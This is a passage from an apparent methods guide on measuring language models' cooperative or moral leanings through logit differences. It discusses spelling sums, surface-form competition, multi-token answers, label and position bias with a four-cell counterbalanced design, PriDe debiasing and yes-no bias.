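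Logit differences can also change a lot when accuracy barely changes. Accuracy stays the same when a logit difference falls from +3 to +1, and it can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. Zeng and colleagues switched SmolVLM-500M from yes-or-no answers to options labelled A and B on 104 questions about charts. The model's accuracy rose by only one percentage point, although 40 answers changed from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong.

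For cooperation, a researcher has to repeat the test with the actual action words. The researcher runs the prompt once with each ending, reads the natural token in each case and reports both logit differences. Reading the bare "Cooperate" after "Answer:" is less informative because both action words then lack their usual leading space, and their ratio may reflect little more than how often each word appears without one.

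### Adding up the spellings

A single run of the model gives the probability of every token, so a researcher doesn't have to pick one spelling. The next token can be "Cooperate" or "cooperate" but never both, which means that the probability of either one is the sum of the two. Let C be the set of tokens that count as cooperation and D the set that count as defection. The summed logit difference is

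LD = log Σ_{t∈C} P(t) − log Σ_{t∈D} P(t)

As in the two-token case, the softmax denominator cancels, and the formula works equally well with exp(z) in place of the probabilities.

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next token:

| Spelling | Cooperate | Defect | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Lowercase | 0.10 | 0.02 | +1.61 |
| Sum | 0.28 | 0.24 | +0.15 |

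A researcher who reads only the capitalised pair will report a slight leaning towards defection. Summing the probabilities of the capitalised and lowercase spellings gives a slight leaning towards cooperation, because the lowercase spelling adds 56% to the probability of "Cooperate" and only 9% to that of "Defect". This changes the logit difference by log(1.56) − log(1.09), or about +0.35. The change would be zero if the lowercase spelling added the same percentage to both words, however common that spelling was.

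Averaging the two logit differences would give +0.70, which is too high because both pairs get the same weight, although the lowercase pair has less than a third of the probability. Taking the best-scoring spelling of each answer, as Zeng and colleagues did, gives −0.20 again, because the capitalised spelling is more probable for both words. With n spellings of each answer, this method can differ from the sum by up to log(n), which is 0.69 for two spellings and 1.39 for four.

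Several recent studies use sums. To measure moral judgments, Shi adds up eight tokens:

- for approval: "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes"
- for disapproval: "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no"

The list mixes spellings of one word with a different word that gives the same verdict. This works when a prompt asks whether an action is acceptable, as Shi's two main templates do, because "yes" and "acceptable" then mean the same thing. Some prompts ask whether an excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule. "Yes" still expresses approval there, but "acceptable" doesn't directly answer the question. A question such as "Do you defect?" would reverse the meaning of "yes". The printed list also has no forms with a leading space, which would matter after a prompt ending in "Answer:".

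Other lists include forms with a leading space. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* pools five forms of "True", two of them with a leading space, and the corresponding forms of "False". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* uses six forms each of "HIGH" and "LOW": three capitalizations, each with and without a space. These twelve tokens held at least 0.98 of the probability on every run of every model, so any forms missing from the list could have held at most 0.02.

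Counting more spellings of an answer can make a readout more or less accurate. On 500 questions about objects in images, Zeng and colleagues found that admitting more spellings raised the accuracy of SmolVLM-256M from 71.8% to 75.0% but lowered that of TinyLLaVA-1.1B from 82.4% to 78.4%. In one case where the right answer was "no", the added spellings increased TinyLLaVA's logit difference in favour of "yes" from +0.156 to +1.297. These results used the best-scoring spelling of each answer, and summing over spellings might have done better or worse. The reason to sum is that it correctly describes how the model divides its probability between the answers, whether or not the model favours the right one.

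Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe their readout as covering "the two action tokens", which could mean the words with or without a leading space. Their prompts end with a full stop after an instruction to state the answer as one word, and a space or a new line would be equally normal next. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a two-token probability of 0.393 for "Cooperate", so it leaned towards "Defect". That leaning would reverse if other spellings added about 55% to the probability of "Cooperate" and nothing to that of "Defect". This would shift the logit difference by 0.43, somewhat more than the correction of 0.35 in the worked example. Llama-3-70B's logit difference of +1.52 would be harder to reverse, because other spellings of "Defect" would have to add more than three and a half times the probability of the token itself.

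### Synonyms and surface-form competition

Different words for the same answer also divide its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. In one of its examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that has not seen the options may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not among them. "Puddle" can then outscore "Whirlpool bath" even though the model gives far more probability to baths than to puddles.

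In another example, GPT-3 correctly scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", it scored "Canada" higher. A method that scores one fixed phrase per answer tends to favour answers with few common paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for how probable each phrase is in general, which improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most of their datasets.

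Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can change an answer at all. Add up the probabilities of the listed answers and call the rest of the probability r. In the worst case, all of r belongs to synonyms of the second-placed answer. The winner is therefore safe if

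r < P(first) − P(second)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the probability left for all other answers, r, is 0.10. This is smaller than the 0.20 gap between the two, so counting synonyms could not reverse their order.

The worked example from the prisoner's dilemma fails this test. Summed over spellings, cooperation has a probability of 0.28 and defection 0.24, a gap of only 0.04, while the remaining 0.48 is on other tokens. By the same worst-case reasoning, the logit difference could be as low as log(0.28/0.72), or −0.94, if all the remaining probability belonged to defection, and as high as log(0.76/0.24), or +1.15, if it all belonged to cooperation. In practice much of it may belong to neither, since the model could be about to write "I" or "Let". In the clinical study, at most 0.02 was on other tokens, so synonyms could have changed the sign of the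 logit difference only when it was within about 0.04 of zero.

Naming the allowed answers in the prompt is one way to reduce r. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with three sets of multiple-choice questions on six models released from 2020 to 2022. They gave each model the question alone, with the answers in a sentence, or with lettered answers. When the prompt included one worked example and lettered answers, every model put nearly all its probability on the listed choices.

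Accuracy did not consistently rise with the probability on the listed answers. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, even though the listed answers had the least probability in that format. GPT-3 davinci's accuracy hardly changed between formats. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, did well only when the prompt listed the answers.

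On MMLU, showing the models the answer choices without the question raised the average probability on those answers from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by about 3 more points but improved accuracy by about 12 points. The list of answers mainly affected the total probability the models gave to the listed answers, while the question affected how they divided that probability among them.

A logit difference measures only how probability is divided between the two action words. Cooperation prompts usually name both actions, which probably favors "Cooperate" over synonyms such as "collaborate" and means that more probability is lost to other spellings than to synonyms. If a researcher rewrites a prompt to put more probability on the two action words, the division between them may also change, and the new logit difference describes the new prompt. Summing the probabilities of more tokens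 doesn't require changing the prompt.

Choosing which synonyms to include in the sum is partly a matter of judgement. "Collaborate" clearly belongs with "cooperate", and "betray" with "defect". "Confess" means defection in the story about two prisoners but has no clear meaning in a bare table of payoffs. Searching harder for synonyms of one action than of the other biases the result, though a longer list is not a bias in itself, because each synonym adds only the probability the model gives it. To guard against this bias, a researcher can fix both lists before looking at the results and check the most probable tokens that neither list covers.

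### Answers of several tokens

Answers often span several tokens, depending on the model, though each answer discussed so far has been a single token. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used Llama-family models to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Their tokenizer splits "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and "REFUTES" into "REF" and "UTES".

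One option is first-token scoring, which reads only the first piece of each answer. The other is whole-string scoring, which multiplies the probability of each piece given the prompt and the pieces before it:

P(answer) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | piece 1) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

In practice, the researcher appends each answer to the prompt in turn, runs the model on the result and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The logit difference is then log P(cooperate) − log P(defect). If an answer has several spellings, the researcher sums their probabilities before taking the log.

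The two methods can disagree. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Cooperate" into "Co" and "operate", and "Defect" into "Def" and "ect", and the model assigns these probabilities:

| | First piece | Second piece, given the first | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Defect | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Logit difference | +0.31 | | −0.20 |

First-token scoring counts any word whose first token is "Co" as cooperation, which can include "Consider" and "Compete", depending on the tokenizer. In *Stability Regimes*, the most probable first token rarely belonged to a different label from the most probable whole label. The researchers also recorded the first-token probabilities to find these cases.

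Whole-string scoring tends to give lower scores to words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, because each extra piece multiplies the result by a number no greater than one. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, rescales the whole-string probabilities to sum to one across all labels, with the aim of making labels of different lengths comparable. This does not remove the effect of length, because dividing both probabilities by the same total leaves their ratio, and so the logit difference, unchanged. Averaging the log-probabilities over the pieces does change the ratio but can overcorrect for length, as *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found with verbs of one and two tokens.

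An answer token can also be the start of a longer word. If the tokenizer encodes "Defective" as "Defect" and "ive", the probability of "Defective" counts towards "Defect" unless the researcher checks what comes next. This problem is much worse with numbers. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models how much to take from a shared resource, from 0 to 30 units. The best amount for the group was about 11.5 units per player, and self-interested players would each take about 18.4. An answer of 2 is therefore very restrained and an answer of 20 is greedy, but some tokenizers begin both with the token "2".

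Suppose a model gives "2" a probability of 0.50 as the first digit, then ends its answer there 10% of the time, adds "0" 50% of the time and adds "3" the other 40%. The probability of taking 2 units is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for 20 and 0.20 for 23. First-token scoring would assign the full 0.50 to the restrained answer of 2 units. Montero-Porras and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the probabilities of the two digits and counting a single digit as a complete answer only if the next token ended the reply.

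Two-action games have the same problem when the labels are "Option J" and "Option F". Both begin with "Option", so the logit difference between their first tokens is always zero. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) reports that first-token scoring works well when no two labels share a first token, and otherwise uses the shortest beginning that distinguishes each label from the rest. Here, the simplest solution is to end the prompt with "Option", without a space after it, and compare the tokens " J" and " F", which include the space.

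## Preferences for a label or a position, and how to cancel them

Labels such as A and B carry little of the meaning of the action names they replace, but a model may still favour one letter over the other. It may also favour whichever option the prompt lists first. Most prompts list A before B, so these two preferences are hard to tell apart, and results from a single prompt cannot distinguish either one from a preference for cooperation.

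Recent models still have such preferences. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models on sorting items into ordered categories and always took the top-scoring answer, so random sampling could not change the results. Reversing the order of the category labels in the prompt changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of each model's answers, with GPT-5.4 the least affected.

### Why one swap is not enough

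Suppose a prompt labels cooperation A and defection B, and lists A first. Exchanging the payoffs while leaving the rest of the prompt alone changes cooperation's letter to B and also moves it to second place, so a change in the logit difference could come from the new letter or the new position.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer to each question through the slots A, B, C and D. Some models avoided D, but D was always last, and the paper notes that its method cannot tell whether they were avoiding the letter or the position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure, typically with options labelled (A) to (D), and describes the effect as position bias, though a preference for a letter would produce the same pattern.

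Each letter was the right answer about equally often in the pedagogy benchmark, which gave its scores some protection from a preference for a label or position. The ordinary scores were therefore very close to the average over the four arrangements. A game in which A always means cooperation doesn't have this protection.

### The four-cell design

To separate the two preferences, a researcher has to vary the cooperative option's letter and position independently, which takes four prompts. For example, a model might have a stance of +0.4, a preference for the letter A of +1.1 and a preference for the first position of +0.3. Each preference adds its value to the logit difference when it favours the cooperative option and subtracts it when it favours the other option.

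| Cooperation is | Option list in the prompt | Calculation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, printed first | A cooperates, B defects | 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.3 | +1.8 |
| A, printed second | B defects, A cooperates | 0.4 + 1.1 − 0.3 | +1.2 |
| B, printed first | B cooperates, A defects | 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.3 | −0.4 |
| B, printed second | A defects, B cooperates | 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.3 | −1.0 |

The same model appears to favour cooperation in two of the prompts and defection in the other two. In the usual layout, where cooperation is labelled A and listed first, the odds are about 6 to 1 for cooperation, but a stance of +0.4 on its own would give odds of about 1.5 to 1.

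Write LD(A1) for the reading when cooperation is A and comes first, LD(B2) for the reading when it is B and comes second, and so on. The average of all four gives the stance, because each pull is positive in two cells and negative in the other two:

stance = [LD(A1) + LD(A2) + LD(B1) + LD(B2)] / 4 = (1.8 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 1.0) / 4 = +0.4

For the pull to A, subtract the two readings in which cooperation is B from the two in which it is A. For the pull to the first position, subtract the readings in which cooperation comes second from those in which it comes first:

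pull to A = [LD(A1) + LD(A2) − LD(B1) − LD(B2)] / 4 = (1.8 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 1.0) / 4 = +1.1

pull to first = [LD(A1) − LD(A2) + LD(B1) − LD(B2)] / 4 = (1.8 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.0) / 4 = +0.3

A researcher who runs only some of the cells gets an average that may still contain one or both pulls.

| Prompts | Average | What the average contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is A and comes first | +1.8 | Stance and both pulls |
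| Cooperation is always A, in both positions | +1.5 | Stance and the pull to A |
| Cooperation always comes first, under both letters | +0.7 | Stance and the pull to first |
| A always comes first, cooperation under both letters | +0.4 | Stance |
| All four | +0.4 | Stance |

In this example, reordering the options while cooperation keeps the letter A removes only the preference for a position, which is the smaller of the two. Researchers could plausibly make this mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study of 43 models in which a preference for "A" persisted even though the researchers had randomised the order of the options.

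Exchanging the payoffs under a fixed A-then-B list gives the right stance if the effects are additive. It cannot show how much of the bias comes from the label and how much from the position, because half the difference between +1.8 and −1.0 is +1.4, the sum of the two pulls. The pull of +0.13 towards X that Ong's results implied for GPT-4o also combines the two.

An action can also come first in several parts of a game prompt. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the final instruction lists A before B, and the payoff sentences begin with the outcome in which both players choose A. Reversing the order of the actions in the final instruction measures only the effect of order in that line. To measure the full effect of order, a researcher also has to reverse the payoff sentences and the list of actions.

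The design works best with neutral labels. If the labels were Cooperate and Defect, two of the four cells would call the selfish action "Cooperate", as Ong did deliberately, and a change in the answer might then reflect the word's meaning. Yes-or-no questions also introduce a preference for the affirmative answer, which these four cells do not isolate.

### Whether the effects add up

The calculation is valid if each pull changes the logit difference by the same amount whichever action it favours. Four readings and three unknowns leave one comparison to test this, the interaction contrast:

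interaction = [LD(A1) − LD(A2) − LD(B1) + LD(B2)] / 4 = (1.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.0) / 4 = 0

Moving cooperation from second place to first raises the logit difference by 0.6 with either label, from +1.2 to +1.8 when cooperation is A and from −1.0 to −0.4 when it is B. Because the two changes are equal, the contrast is zero.

The contrast also compares two estimates of the stance, one from each label order. The readings A1 and B2 come from prompts that list A before B, and the readings A2 and B1 come from prompts that list B before A. Each pair averages +0.4. The interaction is half the difference between the two averages.

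Suppose the last reading is +0.2 instead of −1.0. The A-first prompts give a stance of +1.0, the B-first prompts give +0.4, and the interaction is +0.3. The average is +0.7, which matches neither layout. Perhaps the model makes more mistakes with the payoffs when the letters are out of alphabetical order. The researcher should report the estimate for each layout, since the average depends on how many prompts use each one.

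A zero contrast does not prove that the letter and the position act separately. A model that favours A by 1.4 logits when A comes first and by 0.8 when it comes second, whatever A stands for, would produce the four readings in the first table. This can be described as a pull to A of 1.1 and a pull to first of 0.3, or as a single preference for A that weakens when A comes second. The stance is +0.4 either way.

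The test has to use logits, because effects that add exactly in logits can look like an interaction in probabilities. As two-token probabilities, the readings are 0.86, 0.77, 0.40 and 0.27, so putting cooperation first adds 9 percentage points when cooperation is A and 13 when it is B. Real readings will rarely give a contrast of exactly zero, so a researcher needs to repeat the four cells with different payoffs and wordings and put an interval around each estimate.

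### The letter or the place in the list

In 2023, most researchers who noticed that models favoured certain options attributed this to the options' position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tested that explanation on 20 models. It first showed how large the effect could be. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53.1% on MMLU with the questions unchanged, 68.2% when every right answer was A, and 41.2% when every right answer was D.

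They then separated letter from position in two ways. In one version of the quiz, they shuffled the letters, so B could label the option in any position. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an answer directly. To measure bias, they grouped the questions by the letter of the right answer and took the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups. This standard deviation would be close to zero for a model that treated all the letters alike.

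| Version of the quiz (GPT-3.5-turbo) | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling put each letter in every position, so it should have reduced the spread between letters if the spread came from a preference for certain positions. It made little difference, but removing the letters eliminated most of the spread. The researchers concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause.

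Position still mattered for some models. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA remained clearly biased without letters. In two versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC, which suggests that the letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the researchers then had to compare whole answers instead of single tokens, and some of the improvement may come from that change.

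Position can outweigh labels in other tasks. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports a strong preference for early candidates in lists of up to 160, especially among smaller models. The preference persisted when the researchers reversed the index labels, so it depended on position. Choices among 160 candidates are a poor guide to behavior in a two-action game, and quiz answers are not much better. *GYROval* attributes option bias to the labels, but describes the bias as model-specific and its direction as disputed. Researchers therefore need to measure the bias in the particular model and game prompt they are studying.

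### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Asking every question in every arrangement is expensive when there are many options. The 2023 study therefore introduced PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which measures the bias on a small sample of questions and corrects the rest. PriDe relies on the study's division of each probability into a prior for the label and a preference for the option's content, and it has three steps:

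1. Take a sample, such as 5% of the questions. Keep the labels in their usual order and rotate the options through them, so that each option appears once beside each label.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has contributed once to every label's average, so the contents add the same constant to each. Applying softmax removes the constant and leaves the prior.
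3. Average the priors over the sampled questions. For every remaining question, divide the observed probability of each label by its prior and rescale the results to sum to one.

With two actions, the rotations are the two prompts that list A first. In the worked example, the log-odds of A over B are +1.8 when A means cooperation and +1.0 when A means defection. Their average, +1.4, is the log-odds of the prior, or a probability of 0.80 for A. Dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting its log-odds, so the corrected reading is 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4.

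The prior of +1.4 combines the preference for the label A with the preference for the first position. The researchers knew this but saw no need to separate the two, because their aim was to remove the bias. PriDe therefore cannot show whether a model prefers the label, the position, or both.

Taking logarithms before averaging changes the result. The simpler correction of averaging the probability of the cooperative option over the two arrangements gives 0.56, or a logit difference of only +0.26. The researchers noticed the same effect in their own results, where averaging over arrangements made the models' predictions less confident.

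With a 5% sample, PriDe takes about 1.15 runs per question instead of 4 for a four-option quiz, and 1.05 runs per prompt instead of 2 for a game with two actions. A logit readout takes so little compute that a researcher can usually run every arrangement and avoid the assumptions behind PriDe.

One assumption is that the model's stance does not depend on the order of the options. The example with an interaction of +0.3 violates this assumption. PriDe would return a stance of +1.0 if applied to the A-first prompts, and the calculation would not show that the B-first prompts give +0.4.

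PriDe also requires the prior estimated on the sample to hold for the other prompts. Suppose a researcher estimates a prior of +1.4 on first-round prompts and applies it to prompts with a long history, where the combined pull is only +0.6. A model with a stance of +0.4 towards cooperation would have an observed logit difference of +1.0 on the long-history prompts. Subtracting the prior would give −0.4, which wrongly indicates an equally strong leaning towards defection.

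In the 2023 tests, priors carried over fairly well between school subjects, although accuracy fell slightly when the new questions were very different. The researchers advise re-estimating the prior in such cases. Earlier answers in the prompt seem to be a more serious problem for games. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA avoided C with no worked examples in the prompt and favoured it with five. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, changing the order of the examples altered more than 30% of the answers of Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models. A history of earlier rounds also puts past answers in the prompt, so it could change the prior similarly.

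When the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the spread on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 4.5.

### A pull to the letter A in games

The clearest evidence of a letter preference in games comes from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, in which models played repeated games with two actions, A and B, and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the prompt did not reveal, so the model had to estimate it from the history.

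To test whether models acted on these estimates, the researchers trained a linear probe to recover the model's estimate of the opponent. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal values. From the estimate, they calculated the best response, the action with the higher expected payoff. Because the payoffs were random, neither A nor B was systematically the best response.

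Over 1,000 games, the probability the model gave the best response depended heavily on its letter. When the best response was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9 (a logit difference above 2.2). When it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even where the internal estimate clearly favoured B.

A always came first in these prompts, so the researchers reran the games with B first. The extra probability stayed with A. Together, the two runs form the four-cell design, with the best response in place of cooperation, because each letter is the best response in some games and each order appears. The preference for A is therefore stronger than any preference for the first position. Position could still have a smaller effect, which would reduce the preference for A when B comes first. The four contrasts would measure the size of that effect.

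The bias seems to arise when the model chooses an answer. The probes recovered the opponent's strategy about equally well when the labels were A and B, B and A, or Z and Y. A model can therefore have a good estimate of its opponent's strategy and still choose the wrong action because of the letter that labels it.

When the researchers wrote the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy into the prompt, the bias towards A decreased. The probabilities became more balanced between the letters, and the model chose the best response more often when it was labelled B. If the estimate had only strengthened the model's preference for the best response, that action should have gained probability under both letters. The more even balance suggests that the preference for A itself became weaker. However, reducing the letter bias this way did not consistently raise the models' payoffs.

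The preferred letter also varies between models. Llama 3.1 70B favoured A, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B. Because B was listed second, a preference for that letter would look the same as a preference for the last position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little of the bias. Claude's reasoning included a belief about the opponent, much as the researchers' modified prompts did.

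If A stood for cooperation in every prompt, Llama 3.1 70B would therefore seem more cooperative than it is, and GPT-5.4 mini would seem less cooperative than it is. A comparison of the two models could then reflect their preferences for particular letters.

### A study that kept the labels fixed

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* shows which conclusions can still be drawn without counterbalancing. The researchers had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters play repeated games, with or without a short message to the other player before each move. The cooperative action was always labeled A and always came first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose A in 58.6% of moves without messages and 82.1% with them.

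The figure of 58.6% is hard to interpret because a modest bias toward A could push a model with no stance above 50%. The increase is more informative because a constant bias would cancel out of the difference in log-odds, which is 1.17 (from +0.35 to +1.52). The bias would not fully cancel if the messages changed it, for example by making the models more likely to fall back on a favourite letter.

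Messages raised the share of A by 18 to 23 percentage points in all four games, including Harmony, where A is the better choice whatever the other player does. The messages could have done this by encouraging cooperation or by strengthening a preference for A. Running some of the games with cooperation as B would distinguish these explanations, because the share of B should rise if the messages encourage cooperation.

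The study's main finding is that the rate at which players switch actions from one round to the next fell from 63.8% to 18.9% over all the games. This measure treats A and B alike, so a player who always chooses A gets the same score as one who always chooses B. A letter preference can still affect it. If every move were an independent draw, a rise in the share of A from 58.6% to 82.1% would reduce switching from 49% to 29%. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching fell from about 69% to 23%, so a change in the overall share of A cannot explain the whole drop.

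In a further experiment, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. Adding it in the later layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B raised the logit of A relative to B. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the added direction could push the models towards cooperation or towards the letter A. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of message differ in the action they favour as well as in meaning.

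### Randomising and crossing

Affonso instead randomly drew one of six letter pairs for each trial and, separately, the order of the options. For the biases to cancel, each letter in a pair also has to stand for cooperation about equally often. If J always meant cooperation when the pair was J and F, a preference for J over F would remain in every trial with that pair.

With a balanced assignment, letter preferences cannot explain cooperation rates as far apart as 1.5% and 71.5%. A model that always picked the same letter from each pair would cooperate in about half of its trials. Every model played at least 56 cooperation-game trials, so the standard error around 50% is at most about 7 percentage points. The 71.5% rate is three standard errors above 50%, and the 1.5% rate is even further from it.

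Randomising is less effective at cancelling label and order effects in small samples. Affonso writes that these effects average out over five trials per condition for 16 of the models, and over one trial per condition for the nine frontier models. With only one trial per condition, the effects can cancel only across different games and opponents.

In the worked example, with random letters and positions, each reading is 0.4 ± 1.1 ± 0.3, which has a standard deviation of 1.14. The average of five readings has a standard error of 0.51, which is larger than the stance of 0.4, so the average is negative about 19% of the time. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take about 130 readings, whereas crossing the letters and positions gives +0.4 from four readings.

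Under random assignment, label and position preferences also affect the cooperation rate, whereas they would cancel in an average of logits. A model with a stance of +0.4 and no other preferences would cooperate 60% of the time. With the preferences from the worked example, the rate averaged over the four cells is 57%, and with a preference of 5 logits for one letter it is 50%. Two models with the same stance can therefore have different rates, and the one with the stronger letter preference will look closer to indifferent.

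An average over random assignments does not show how strong the preferences were, but a researcher who recorded the letter and position in every trial can still estimate them by comparing trials in which cooperation had one letter with trials in which it had the other. These estimates will be noisier than those from a crossed design with the same number of trials, because chance may have put cooperation first more often under one letter.

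A researcher can also combine the two methods by running all four cells for each of Affonso's six letter pairs, which takes 24 forward passes per game, and randomising details that are too numerous to cross, such as the payoffs. The four cells remove the preference within each pair, and the differences between pairs show whether the stance depends on the letters chosen.

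## Yes-or-no questions: separating the word, the position and the verdict

The prompts discussed so far name two actions and ask the model to choose one. A researcher can instead ask about a single action, as in "Do you approve of cooperating? Answer yes or no", and subtract the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". This avoids the need for two neutral action names, but "yes" can score higher even in a model with no leaning towards cooperation, because it is a common word, because it is usually printed first, or because it endorses whatever the question describes. As with letter labels, a constant bias towards "yes" cancels if the researcher also asks "Do you approve of defecting?", where "no" stands for cooperation, subtracts the logit of "yes" from the logit of "no", and averages the two results.

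Approval also differs from choice. Even without any bias, a model may answer yes to "Do you approve of cooperating?" and no to "Will you cooperate?" when the payoffs favour defecting.

### Answering no to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice. Later work calls this the yes-no bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. One question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both advises you to stay on the call in the first case and to leave it in the second.

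The researchers ran four studies. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, and nine were collective-action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In two others, with 474 and 491 people, they tested reworded dilemmas and everyday ones adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the everyday dilemmas differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no". For the four models, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

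The collective-action problems most closely resemble a prisoner's dilemma, and the models answered them more altruistically than people did. But how altruistic a model looks can depend on whether the altruistic option requires action. In questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required them to act, and 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

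A preference for inaction, known as omission bias, is hard to distinguish from a preference for the word "no", because "no" often means doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of questions in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In one version of a pair, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the pairs and "yes" to both in 1% to 23%.

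Lee and colleagues count a pair of "no" answers as omission bias. However, "no" meant inaction in every question, so a model biased towards the word "no" would give the same answers. This problem is limited in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where neither action is the default, but it arises again in games about a shared resource, where cooperating often means not taking more.

Training for conversation may cause the yes-no bias. The fourth study described in Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the version tuned as a chatbot showed the bias. The other two were a version with no such tuning and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments.

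The results differ for factual questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" in 12 open-weight models, half base and half instruction-tuned. "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions, but the models leaned moderately towards "no". Here instruction tuning usually reduced the bias. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the tuned version. Chat training might make models both better at answering factual questions and more reluctant to approve of things, which would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tested this.

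### Pairs of opposite questions

A double "no" shows that something other than stance affects the answers, but it does not show whether the cause is the word, its position or the verdict. Huang designed a set of prompts to separate these three possible causes and used them to give 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Counting each model's reasoning settings separately, the study tested 23 configurations. It collected 1.35 million answers at temperature 1, mostly in July and August 2026. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

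Each dilemma offers one course of action that follows cost-benefit reasoning and one that follows a moral rule. Huang scores leanings towards the cost-benefit course as positive. The same method works for cooperation if leanings towards cooperating are scored as positive instead.

The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that present the same decision and differ in one feature of the answer. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses cooperation when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Then

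z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the stance and b measures the pull towards "yes". Both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time to "Do you approve of cooperating?" and 20% of the time to "Do you oppose cooperating?". "No" is the cooperative answer to the second question, so p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.80. This gives z = +0.10, a slight leaning towards cooperation, and b = −0.50, a strong pull towards "no". The first question alone would suggest a clear leaning towards defection.

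The value of b still combines the word with its position, because most prompts say "yes or no". Huang therefore also used prompts that say "no or yes". If d₁ is the bias with "yes" printed first and d₂ the bias with "no" printed first, then

word term = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position term = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

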